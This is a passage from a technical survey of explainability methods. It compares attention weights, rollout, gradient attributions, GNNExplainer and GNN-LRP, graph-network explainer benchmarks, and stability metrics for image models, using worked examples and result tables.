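|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

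The original weights were the most useful on three datasets, but on the anaemia data the rival's weights were at least as good. On both sets of film reviews, the rival's weights were worse than equal weights. However, the BiLSTM had read the whole text before computing its weights, so they may carry information about context that the MLP could not obtain itself. The test therefore shows that the weights help another model, but not that they describe how the BiLSTM itself uses each word.

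Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. If a word's attention weight should measure how far the prediction depends on that word, Jain and Wallace's correlations are a serious problem for BiLSTM models, and Wiegreffe and Pinter do not dispute those correlations. If the weights only need to pick out useful words, the MLP results support using them as explanations.

### Attention rollout

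Every layer of a transformer mixes information between tokens, so the last layer's attention weights apply to positions that already combine information from several tokens. But unlike a BiLSTM, a transformer has attention matrices that record part of this mixing. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, multiplies these matrices to trace the last layer's weights back to the input tokens.

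Consider two layers and two tokens, X and Y, where the model classifies the text from X's final vector. Each row lists the weights that one token gives to X and Y:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.9\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, 90% of X's attention weight is on Y's position. But after the first layer, 80% of the vector at that position comes from X. The total weight on input X is therefore $0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.8=0.78$, and the total on input Y is $0.1\times0.4+0.9\times0.2=0.22$. These are the entries in the first row of $A^2A^1$.

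This product ignores the residual connections. The usual correction replaces each matrix $A$ with $\tfrac12A+\tfrac12I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so that half of each new vector comes from the same token's old vector. A model with several heads needs one matrix per layer, which rollout gets by averaging the heads. The choice of one half is an assumption, and it matters:

| Calculation | Score for X | Score for Y |
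|---|---|---|
| Last layer's weights only | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Both layers, no residual connections | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Both layers, half through residual connections | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Both layers, nine tenths through residual connections | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Rollout also ignores the value vectors that the weights multiply. If X has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, it adds a vector of length 0.09. Y, with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5, adds one of length 0.5. Rollout also leaves out the MLPs, the normalisation layers and the final classifier, so it gives the same scores for every class. AttnLRP includes all these parts.

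In *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data*, Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023) explain predictions using the single strongest path through the layers, whereas rollout adds up all paths. In the example without residual connections, the path from X through Y's position back to X has a strength of $0.8\times0.9=0.72$, so X is the explanation. Their nodes are groups of columns, such as all the soil types in a forest dataset. To avoid averaging heads, they train a second transformer with one head per layer to imitate the original, and explain that one instead. Its training also includes a term that rewards evenly spread attention. The explanation therefore applies to the original model only to the extent that the two models work in the same way, and they may work differently even if their predictions are similar.

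### Agreement between methods in two text models

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2022) repeated the correlation test with a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer. It compared raw attention weights in the BiLSTM and rollout in DistilBERT with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. Each figure below is a Kendall τ, averaged over 500 texts and three training runs. The first column of results averages attention's agreement with all five methods.

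| Dataset and model | Attention with the five methods | Integrated gradients with LIME | Integrated gradients with DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, BiLSTM | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| IMDb, DistilBERT | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| SST-2, BiLSTM | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| MNLI, BiLSTM | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| MNLI, DistilBERT | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Quora, BiLSTM | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
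| Quora, DistilBERT | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| SNLI, BiLSTM | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| SNLI, DistilBERT | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Attention agreed poorly with the other methods on both models, averaging 0.18 for the BiLSTM and 0.17 for DistilBERT across the datasets. The architectures differed mainly in how well the other methods agreed with one another. On film reviews, integrated gradients and LIME ranked words similarly for the BiLSTM but not for DistilBERT. For a transformer, low agreement with these methods is therefore weak evidence against attention, because they don't share a ranking that attention could match.

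The BiLSTM's advantage was smaller on MNLI, Quora and SNLI, where the model compares two texts. DistilBERT also differs from the BiLSTM in size and pretraining, so the experiment does not show that self-attention alone caused the disagreement. DeepLIFT passes credit back layer by layer, and its low agreement on DistilBERT may be partly because it lacks suitable rules for attention.

Kendall's τ also gives unimportant words as much influence as important ones. In one sentence about a film, almost all methods highlighted the word "technically", yet their average τ was 0.01. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop judging explanations by rank correlation and ask people whether the explanations match human intuition. Rank correlation is a poor test of faithfulness, but asking people would test plausibility instead.

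When all attention weights were made equal, the BiLSTM's accuracy on MNLI fell only from 0.667 to 0.659, while DistilBERT's fell from 0.779 to 0.599. DistilBERT clearly depends on its attention weights, but attention rollout agreed with the attribution methods no better than the BiLSTM's weights did. A model may therefore depend on attention even when its weights are not a good guide to the importance of individual words.

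### Does the score have the right sign?

Attention weights are always positive, so they cannot show that a word counts against a prediction. In their faithfulness violation test, Liu and colleagues remove the token with the largest absolute score. The model's confidence in its prediction should fall if the score is positive and rise if it is negative, and any other result counts as a violation. They average the results over three ways of removing a token, including deletion and masking.

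| Method | Violations, simple attention models | Violations, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weights times length of value vectors | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Gradient times input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Weights times their gradients | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 43.4% |
| Weights times their gradients, all layers | not applicable | 21.2% |

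The simple models have one attention layer on top of another encoder, such as an LSTM or a convolutional network. For the transformers, the rows for attention weights, value vectors and weights times gradients use only the last layer. Including the length of the value vectors helped a little. Rollout was hardly better than random, and its comprehensiveness score of 0.073 was below the 0.136 of the last layer's raw weights.

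The two columns differ in task as well as architecture. Liu and colleagues tested the transformers only on questions about images, while most of the simple models classified text. On the image task, raw attention had about 40% violations even in BUTD, a simple attention model, so the higher rate for transformers may largely come from the task. The task cannot explain the result for integrated gradients, which had only 4% violations on BUTD. In a separate experiment on text, Liu and colleagues added nonlinear layers to the LSTM and convolutional models, and violations rose for almost every method, so depth is probably part of the cause.

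They attribute the failures of raw attention to its lack of a sign, but their results suggest that it also often selects the wrong token. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, raw weights had 31% violations. Multiplying the weights by only the sign of their gradients reduced this to 16%. Multiplying by only the size of the gradients, which left all the scores positive, reduced it to 15%. On news articles, raw weights had 28% violations, which fell to 18% with sign alone and 7% with size alone.

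The full product of weight and gradient had 2% violations on Yelp. In the model with three tokens, the gradient for a weight is the token's vote, which the weight alone leaves out, so the product is the "weight times vote" column in the first table. In a transformer, the product still describes a weight's effect on the output, but it refers to a position whose vector contains information from several tokens.

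### Combining attention with other methods

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) multiplies each attention weight in BERT by its gradient, with negative gradients set to zero, and averages the results over all layers and heads. One version scores each word by how strongly the classification token attends to it. The next table shows comprehensiveness, which measures how much masking the highest-scoring words weakens the model's prediction, so higher is better.

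| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention weights | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Weights times positive gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention weights alone carry some information about BERT's predictions, but combining them with gradients adds much more. The combined score takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, while SHAP takes many passes. Neither method was always better. On IMDb, for example, SHAP did worse in this table but better on sufficiency, the test that keeps only the top words.

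Eggen and colleagues present their scores as Shapley values, which adds little in this version because the value of a group of words is just the sum of one number per word. As they acknowledge, the Shapley formula then returns the same numbers, apart from scale. The improvement over raw attention comes from the gradients.

They also studied an image transformer's sensitivity to concepts such as stripes in pictures of zebras. This sensitivity varied strongly across the image in early layers. In later layers it became more even, while the classification token concentrated its attention on fewer parts of the image. They suspect that self-attention had spread information about the concept across the image. If so, a high attention weight in a late layer shows where the model collected the information, which may not be where the stripes are.

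### Attention in graph networks

Graph attention networks have the same problem on a smaller scale. Earlier work often averaged an edge's attention weights over the layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that this ignores what happens to a message after it crosses the edge. Their method, GATT, lists every route by which messages reach the node being classified. Each time an edge begins such a route, GATT multiplies its weight by the weights of all later steps, then adds up the results:

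$$\phi_{ij}^{v}=\sum_{m=1}^{L}\bigl[A^L A^{L-1}\cdots A^{m+1}\bigr]_{vj}\,A^m_{ji}$$

Here $\phi_{ij}^{v}$ is the score of the edge from node $i$ to node $j$ for a prediction about node $v$, and $L$ is the number of layers. The product in brackets is rollout over the later layers. When $m=L$, there are no later layers, so the product is the identity matrix.

In one of Shin and colleagues' examples, a two-layer network classifies node 27, which has node 40 as a neighbour. The edge from 40 to 27 has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer, and it contributes this amount directly. The edge also has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer, but node 27 keeps only 0.25 of its own first-layer vector in the second layer, so this route contributes $0.9\times0.25=0.225$. The edge's total contribution is 0.475, whereas averaging its two weights gives 0.575.

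To test the GATT scores, Shin and colleagues reduced the attention on one edge at a time and measured the fall in the model's confidence. For GAT, the original graph attention network, the correlation between the scores and these changes was between 0.69 and 0.88 across seven datasets and two depths. For averaged attention, it was between 0.05 and 0.37. Multiplying by the later weights mattered more in deeper networks. Without this step, the correlation on the Pubmed citation network fell from 0.88 to 0.77 with two layers and from 0.85 to 0.42 with three.

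These results do not establish that GAT's attention weights are as informative as the simple text model's, because the two tests differ. The GAT test changes the attention weights themselves, which favours explanations that consist of attention weights, whereas Jain and Wallace removed words from the input. The results also depend on the type of graph attention. For GATv2, a later variant, GATT's correlation with the change in confidence was only 0.03 to 0.27, although GATT was usually good at predicting which changes would alter the predicted class.

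The way the test reduces attention may contribute to this gap. It sets an edge's score to zero before the softmax, which lowers the edge's weight if the score was positive but raises it if the score was negative. GAT shrinks negative scores towards zero before the softmax and GATv2 does not, so the test could raise some of GATv2's weights considerably.

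## Explanations of graph neural networks

The prediction of a graph neural network (GNN) can depend on a feature, a node, an edge or a route through the graph, so many explanation methods for GNNs return a subgraph instead of a list of scores.

### A node that only passes messages on

Suppose a graph has three nodes in a line, A–B–C, with the features 1, 0 and 3. In each of two layers, every node adds its neighbours' values to its own, and the output is A's final value. After the first layer, A has $1+0=1$ and B has $1+0+3=4$. After the second, A has $1+4=5$.

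The output is $2x_A+2x_B+x_C$, so gradient times input scores A at 2, B at 0 and C at 3, which add up to the output of 5. B's score is 0 because its feature is zero, but deleting B lowers the output to 1 because C's value can then no longer reach A.

Scores for single edges can count the same loss twice. Deleting A–B lowers the output by 4, and deleting B–C lowers it by 3, but deleting both lowers it by only 4. C's message needs both edges, so both scores include the loss of that message. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, give the example of an edge that matters only when another path forms a cycle with it. They argue that a linear combination of individual contributions cannot describe such joint effects.

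### GNNExplainer's mask

GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph that is enough for the network to make its prediction. Formally, it maximises the mutual information between the prediction $Y$ and the subgraph $G_S$:

$$MI(Y,G_S)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G_S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Since the network is already trained, $H(Y)$ is constant, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction. Even a graph with 30 edges has more than a billion possible sets of edges, so GNNExplainer gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 instead of either keeping or deleting it.

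1. It collects the part of the graph that can affect the prediction. For the label of one node in an $L$-layer network, this is everything within $L$ steps of the node.
2. It gives each edge an adjustable number and converts these numbers, $M$, into mask values $\sigma(M)$ between 0 and 1. The starting numbers can be fixed or random, as *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) notes for methods of this kind.
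3. It multiplies each edge by its mask value, runs the network, and calculates the loss $-\log P(y\mid A\odot\sigma(M),X)$, where $A$ is the table of edges, $X$ the node features and $y$ the predicted class. It adds a penalty for the sum of the mask and another for values that are far from both 0 and 1.
4. It changes $M$ by gradient descent to reduce the loss, without changing the network's weights.
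5. It removes the edges with low mask values. The remaining edges are the explanation.

The size penalty affects the answer. Suppose the output of 5 in the line graph is the log odds of the predicted class. For masks that contain only zeros and ones, the loss is:

| Edges kept | Probability of the class | Loss at 0.05 per edge | Loss at 0.15 per edge | Loss at 0.20 per edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
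| A–B and B–C | 0.993 | **0.11** | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| A–B only | 0.881 | 0.18 | **0.28** | 0.33 |
| None | 0.731 | 0.31 | 0.31 | **0.31** |

The best explanation keeps both edges, one edge or neither, depending on the penalty. A comparison between architectures has to account for this. The same penalty may be lenient for one network and strict for another whose probabilities stay closer to 1, because keeping an edge reduces the second network's loss by less.

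A mask sometimes contains no more information than a gradient. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves that if the output is a sum of the neighbours' contributions, the prediction part of the loss is lowest when the subgraph contains exactly the edges whose gradient times input is positive. Without a size penalty, the ideal mask therefore shows only the sign of each contribution. It can show more when edges depend on one another, as in the line graph.

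GNNExplainer also learns a mask $F$ for node features. It mixes the real feature values with replacement values $Z$ drawn from the data, $X=Z+(X_S-Z)\odot F$, where $X_S$ holds the features of the subgraph's nodes. Setting unimportant features to zero would not work well, because zero may itself be informative.

Ying and colleagues justify the soft mask with an inequality that holds only for convex functions. They found that the mask often worked well even though neural networks are not convex. They also expect explanations of node labels to be connected, since an edge cut off from the node cannot influence its prediction. However, *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) points out that the highest-scoring edges may not form a connected subgraph that contains the node.

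In tests on artificial graphs with known motifs, such as small houses, cycles and grids, GNNExplainer identified the motifs' edges 17.1% more accurately on average than two alternatives, and up to 43.0% more accurately on the hardest dataset. One alternative was a map of gradients, and the other averaged attention weights over the layers of a separately trained graph attention network. The second therefore explained a different model, and Shin and colleagues later showed that this kind of averaging is inaccurate.

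Ying and colleagues also explained a GNN trained on 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. In their example, GNNExplainer highlighted a carbon ring and the groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists know to be mutagenic. A list of atom scores could give high values to one nitrogen and two oxygens without showing whether the bonds between them mattered.

### Relevance for whole walks

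GNN-LRP, which *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) introduced, applies layer-wise relevance propagation to routes through the network. Its unit of explanation is a walk, which *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) defines as a sequence of connected nodes, one for the input and one for each layer. A node can appear twice in a row if the network carries its own value forward. The line graph has five walks that end at A:

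| Walk | Relevance |
|---|---|
| A → A → A | 1 |
| A → B → A | 1 |
| B → A → A | 0 |
| B → B → A | 0 |
| C → B → A | 3 |

To get these numbers, GNN-LRP starts with the output of 5 and divides it between A and B in proportion to their first-layer values, 1 and 4. It then divides each part again. B's 4 becomes 1 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. Ordinary LRP would now add up everything that arrives at A from different routes, whereas GNN-LRP keeps the routes apart. For a graph convolutional network (GCN), whose nodes hold vectors, one step is

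$$R_{jKL\ldots}=\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,w_{j'k}}\;R_{kL\ldots}$$

where $j$ is one entry of node $J$'s vector $h$, $k$ is one entry of node $K$'s, $\lambda_{JK}$ is the strength of the connection between the nodes, and $w_{jk}$ is a trained weight. A common variant gives extra weight to positive $w_{jk}$.

Summing the walk scores by starting node gives 2, 0 and 3, the same scores as gradient times input. Summing the scores of the walks that pass through B gives 4, which is how much the output falls when B is deleted. This match is exact because the network is linear and its connection strengths, unlike a GCN's, do not change when a node is deleted.

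The number of walks grows quickly with depth. In a ring of 30 atoms, where each atom sends messages to itself and its two neighbours, a three-layer network has $30\times3^3=810$ walks, and each further layer triples the total. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* adds up the relevance of walks within a subgraph without listing them, and *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) finds the most relevant walks in polynomial time. The search is exact for walks through single neurons and approximate for walks through nodes. It also works on walks through any feed-forward network, including an MLP, but an MLP's hidden units don't correspond to recognisable objects as a molecule's nodes do.

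GNN-LRP needs suitable rules for each type of network, and the original paper gives rules for three types. So when GNN-LRP explanations differ between two architectures, the rules may be part of the reason, as with AttnLRP in transformers. GNNExplainer, by contrast, uses the same procedure for every GNN whose edges it can mask.

### The largest comparison of graph architectures

Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight GNN architectures and six artificial datasets.

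Six of the explainers use gradients: plain gradients and integrated gradients, each for nodes and for edges, plus guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. CAM takes node scores from the last layer. GNNExplainer learns a new mask for every prediction, while PGExplainer trains an MLP to predict masks. SubgraphX searches for connected subgraphs and scores them with Shapley values. RG-Explainer grows a subgraph with reinforcement learning, and PGM-Explainer fits a simple probabilistic model to the effects of random changes.

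The eight networks include the GCN and the graph attention network (GAT). GraphSAGE averages a node's neighbours, while the graph isomorphism network (GIN) and GraphConv sum them. Cheb collects information from several steps away in every layer. MinCutPool and Set2Set both use GCN layers. MinCutPool merges nodes into clusters, while Set2Set combines the nodes at the end with a recurrent network.

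| Dataset | What the network predicts | Expected explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | whether a random graph has a 3×3 grid attached | the grid |
| Grid-House | whether it has both a grid and a house, or only one | the attached shapes |
| Stars | whether it has one, two, or three to four stars | the stars |
| House-Color | whether the house with a uniform colour is blue or green | that house |
| Shapes | a node's position in a house, if any | the house |
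| Infection | whether a node is infected, one or two steps from infection, or further away | the node itself, a path from an infected node, or all paths of up to two steps |

The task is node classification in the last two datasets and graph classification in the others. Longa and colleagues aimed for a training accuracy of at least 95% and dropped networks that could not reach it. GAT and GraphSAGE fell short on Grid, Grid-House and Stars, so their graph classification results come only from House-Color.

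Plausibility is the AUC between an explainer's node scores and the expected explanation. For explainers that score edges, each node gets the average score of its edges. Fidelity combines the two erasure tests from the first section, averaged over 99 cut-off levels:

$$F=\frac{2\,(1-F_{suf})\,F_{com}}{(1-F_{suf})+F_{com}}$$

$F_{suf}$ is the fall in the predicted class's probability when only the explanation remains, and $F_{com}$ is the fall when the explanation is removed. If these are 0.1 and 0.6, fidelity is 0.72. For node classification, Longa and colleagues used only $F_{suf}$, because removing the explanation could remove the node being classified. They note that using $F_{suf}$ alone favours large explanations.

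They also discarded explanations whose scores were almost all equal, then ranked each network-explainer pair by its best-explained class. The rankings therefore leave out some complete failures and give little information about a network's worst-explained class.

### GCN was easiest to explain and GIN hardest

For whole graphs, the GCN had the best average rank on both plausibility and fidelity, and GIN had the worst. GraphConv had the best results with a single well-chosen explainer. These are some of the plausibility scores on Grid:

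| Explainer | GCN | GIN | Set2Set | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, nodes | 0.364 | 0.108 | 0.176 | 0.097 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.735 | 0.327 | 0.449 | 0.667 |
| SubgraphX | 0.648 | 0.698 | 0.823 | 0.858 |
| RG-Explainer | 0.983 | 0.972 | 0.089 | 0.998 |

GIN's predictions can have a clear explanation despite its low rank. RG-Explainer found the grid almost perfectly in both GIN and the GCN, and its fidelity on graphs with a grid was similar, at 0.796 for GIN and 0.770 for the GCN. GNNExplainer's fidelity on the same graphs was 0.262 for GIN and 0.584 for the GCN. Since RG-Explainer showed that GIN relied on the grid, this is good evidence that GNNExplainer worked worse on GIN.

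Set2Set has the same kind of layers as the GCN but combines the nodes differently at the end. RG-Explainer's plausibility was 0.983 on the GCN and 0.089 on Set2Set. Longa and colleagues conclude that this final step alone can change how easy a network is to explain. But their tables list only one trained network for each combination of architecture and dataset, so part of the gap could be due to variation between training runs.

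They suggest that GCNs may have an advantage because researchers developed and tested most explainers on them. This seems reasonable, since several earlier benchmarks used no other architecture, and GIN's layers here were no more complicated than a GCN's. However, it doesn't explain the results for node labels, where GraphSAGE had the most plausible explanations and GIN the highest fidelity. Explainers tuned to GCNs should have given GCNs an advantage on these tasks too. A direct test would be to tune an explainer's settings on GIN and see whether the ranking reverses.

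Cheb was the hardest network to explain overall for node labels. Longa and colleagues attribute this to the distant nodes it uses in each layer. As with GIN, some methods still worked, including Grad-CAM, whose plausibility for Cheb was between 0.97 and 1.00 on the three house positions in Shapes.

The best type of explainer also depended on the task. Methods that score edges did better when the task was to classify whole graphs, while gradient methods and methods that score nodes did better when it was to label nodes. GNNExplainer had the best average rank for node labels, but this is hard to reconcile with the detailed results for Infection, where its plausibility was 0.50, no better than chance, in every case that passed the filter.

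### Networks that learn only one class

A network with two classes needs to recognise only one of them, because it can assign everything else to the other. Longa and colleagues call this laziness. The scores for PGExplainer on Grid-House show its effect:

| Network | Plausibility, one shape | Fidelity, one shape | Plausibility, both shapes | Fidelity, both shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.795 | 0.121 | 0.756 | 0.784 |
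| Cheb | 0.984 | 0.092 | 0.886 | 0.790 |
| MinCutPool | 0.978 | −0.015 | 0.968 | 0.661 |

When a graph contained only a house or only a grid, PGExplainer highlighted that shape, as a person would expect. But the low fidelity suggests that the shape had little effect on the prediction. If a network predicts "one shape" whenever it doesn't detect both, removing the only shape leaves the prediction unchanged.

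This rule works for the dataset, where every graph has at least one shape, but it is a mistake to present the house as the reason for the prediction. A subgraph can show evidence that is present, but it cannot easily show that something is missing from the rest of the graph. For instance, explaining why a node in Infection is far from any infected node requires showing every nearby path and that none of them contains an infected node.

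The two classes in House-Color differ only in whether the house is blue or green, so neither is a natural default. GraphConv still seems to have learned to treat one of them as the default. Edge gradients had similar plausibility for the blue and green classes (0.99 and 0.95) but very different fidelity (0.87 and 0.19). If chance in training decides which class becomes the default, two models with the same architecture could make identical predictions and need different explanations.

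### Counting stars

Stars requires counting, and no architecture reached 95% training accuracy when it averaged the node vectors. Those that reached it all used sums or another form of pooling that keeps the count, which fits the earlier argument about averages.

Longa and colleagues then gave the trained networks graphs of only one, two, three or four separate stars, without the random graph that had surrounded them in training. Every network predicted "three or four stars" for all of them. The stars, which were the expected explanation, were therefore not enough to produce the right answer when there were one or two, even though the networks classified the full graphs almost perfectly.

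They point out that a sum depends on the number of nodes, so a small subgraph can look very different from the training data. This can lower fidelity even when an explanation is right. Another possibility is that the networks treated the random part of the graph as evidence against a high count. If all the graphs were of similar size, those with more stars had fewer other nodes, and a graph with no other nodes would look like an extreme case of "many stars". The dataset description does not settle this because it is inconsistent. It gives a total of 30 to 50 nodes and stars of 16 nodes each, but four such stars would need 64 nodes.

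Explanations with good scores could still contradict each other. For GIN on graphs with two stars, CAM gave the centre of each star the most importance, while integrated gradients gave it the least. The two methods nevertheless had similar plausibility (0.81 and 0.84) and fidelity (0.73 and 0.72). These measures cannot show whether GIN recognised a star by its centre or by its outer nodes.

The expected explanation can also be larger than necessary. In Grid, the random graphs contain no squares, so a network can detect the grid from a single square. An explainer that correctly highlights only that square would score lower on plausibility because it leaves out the rest of the grid.

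### GNNExplainer on random graphs

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, studied the feature scores from GNNExplainer on graphs that have no motif to find. They trained GCN, GAT and GIN networks with one to four layers to distinguish two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes and about three edges per node. Erdős–Rényi graphs have randomly placed edges. Barabási–Albert graphs grow one node at a time, and each new node connects preferentially to nodes that already have many edges, which creates a few large hubs.

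Each node had four features: its degree (number of edges), its neighbours' average degree, its clustering coefficient (the share of possible edges between its neighbours that exist) and its core number. A node's core number is the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a group of nodes that each have at least $k$ edges to others in the group. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov trained each network in its original form, with another random seed, and with an embedding size of 16, for a total of 36 networks. They repeated this for four more tasks based on real networks of airports, the internet, protein interactions and online trust. Each task had three classes of 100 randomised graphs, and each class preserved a different amount of the original structure.

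All the networks reached 100% accuracy, but the feature scores varied with architecture, depth, embedding size and seed. On the first task, the GCN usually relied more on the neighbours' average degree and the core number than on degree, except when it had four layers. GIN's scores varied most from graph to graph. In the graphs based on the airport network, the clustering coefficient had almost no importance for GIN in any class, but it had more for the GCN and GAT in the class that preserved the most structure. Only the low score for clustering on the first task was consistent across the networks.

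Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to matter most, because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in how degrees are distributed. Their expectation is a weak reason to doubt the explanations. The networks averaged the vectors of all nodes before classifying a graph, and the average degree is about 6 in both kinds. The other two features, neighbours' average degree and core number, separate the graphs more directly. Hubs raise the neighbours' average degree in Barabási–Albert graphs. No node in those graphs can have a core number above 3, while many nodes in an Erdős–Rényi graph of this density have a core number of 4. A network that ignored degree could therefore classify the graphs well.

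The changes between seeds are a more serious problem. Retraining may have produced a network that uses other features, as with the duplicate columns in the customer table, or GNNExplainer may have found another mask for the same behaviour. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov mention both causes but did not separate them, which they could have done by running GNNExplainer several times on one trained network. They also used only one alternative seed and plotted the scores without a summary measure of stability, so their results don't show whether changing the architecture matters more than retraining.

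### Putting molecules into three architectures

These experiments compare GNNs only with other GNNs. Molecules would allow a wider comparison, because an MLP, a GNN and a graph transformer can all predict the same property, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. But their explanations refer to different things, which makes them hard to compare.

An MLP takes a fixed-length list of inputs, such as a molecule's weight and its number of nitro (NO₂) groups. If the MLP's explanation gives the nitro count a score of 0.6 and the molecule has two nitro groups, a researcher might assign 0.3 to each, but that split is the researcher's choice because the MLP's input doesn't include the groups' positions. A GNN's explanation could divide the same total unevenly, giving one group 0.5 and the other 0.1, if only the first is attached to a ring.

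A graph transformer takes each atom as a separate input, but it can pass information between any two atoms. In the line graph, C's value could pass directly to A, so deleting the edge between B and C might have no effect. An edge mask therefore means something different in a graph transformer than in a GNN. Longa and colleagues left transformers out of their study and thought they might need separate benchmarks.

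Scores for atoms avoid some of these problems. Ali and colleagues tested their rules for Graphormer by restoring a molecule's atoms in order of relevance, and researchers could run the same test on a GNN. For an MLP, they could delete atoms and recalculate the descriptors. All three models would then respond to the same changes. However, many of the altered molecules would be chemically impossible, and each model might react to that differently.

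## Whether stability and method rankings carry over between architectures

GNNExplainer worked better on one graph network than on another, and the question of whether results carry over between architectures arises on a larger scale with image models. Researchers tested many explanation methods on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across a picture so that each layer combines only neighbouring positions, and users now apply the same methods to image transformers. Two large benchmarks seem to disagree about whether the best methods for CNNs are also the best for transformers, though their published scores differ less than their conclusions.

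### Measuring stability and comparing rankings

Max-Sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly:

$$\mathrm{MS}(x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le r}\lVert a(x+\delta)-a(x)\rVert$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of scores for the input $x$, and no pixel may change by more than $r$. Lower values mean more stable explanations. Software can't try every possible change $\delta$, so it tries a few at random and keeps the largest result, which may be well below the true maximum. The formula also allows changes that alter the prediction.

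Some stability measures divide the change in an explanation by the size of the original, $\lVert a(x)\rVert$, which can reverse a comparison. If one map has a single bright pixel, which moves, and another has 100 equally bright pixels, of which ten move, the second map has the larger total change but the smaller change relative to its size.

| Map | Change | Change divided by original size |
|---|---|---|
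| One bright pixel, which moves | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 100 bright pixels, ten of which move | 4.47 | 0.45 |

The first map is more stable by the plain formula and less stable by the relative one.

To see whether results carry over between two models, researchers rank the explanation methods on each model and calculate the Spearman correlation of the two rankings. Without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

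where $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks. With 11 methods, if the best one falls to last place and the others keep their order, the correlation is 0.5. If the best two fall to the last two places, it is only 0.1, although the other nine are still in the same order. A low correlation can therefore come from just one or two methods.

### Thirteen methods on eight image models

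Nishankar and colleagues applied 13 explanation methods to one CNN and seven image transformers, using 1,000 photographs. They assessed faithfulness, localisation, stability, complexity and computing time. Eleven methods ran on all eight models, but attention rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16, the standard image transformer.

Six methods use gradients: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and GradientSHAP. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture, VarGrad takes their variance, and GradientSHAP approximates SHAP. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are class activation mapping (CAM) methods, which use the network's last grid of features. Occlusion, LIME and RISE alter the picture and measure the output. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the model's output for the masked picture.

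Nishankar and colleagues measured localisation in two ways. One was the hit rate from the box test in the first section, which is how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The other, which they preferred, was the share of a map's total score that fell inside the object's exact outline, but they calculated it for only six methods.

| Model | How it combines positions | Grad-CAM hit rate | Grad-CAM++ hit rate | Integrated gradients hit rate | Grad-CAM share in outline | VarGrad share in outline |
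|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | small filters | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | attention between all positions | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | attention within windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | attention to a reduced set of positions | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
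| MobileViT-v2 | filters and attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | linear attention | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random map | | about 0.60 | about 0.60 | about 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

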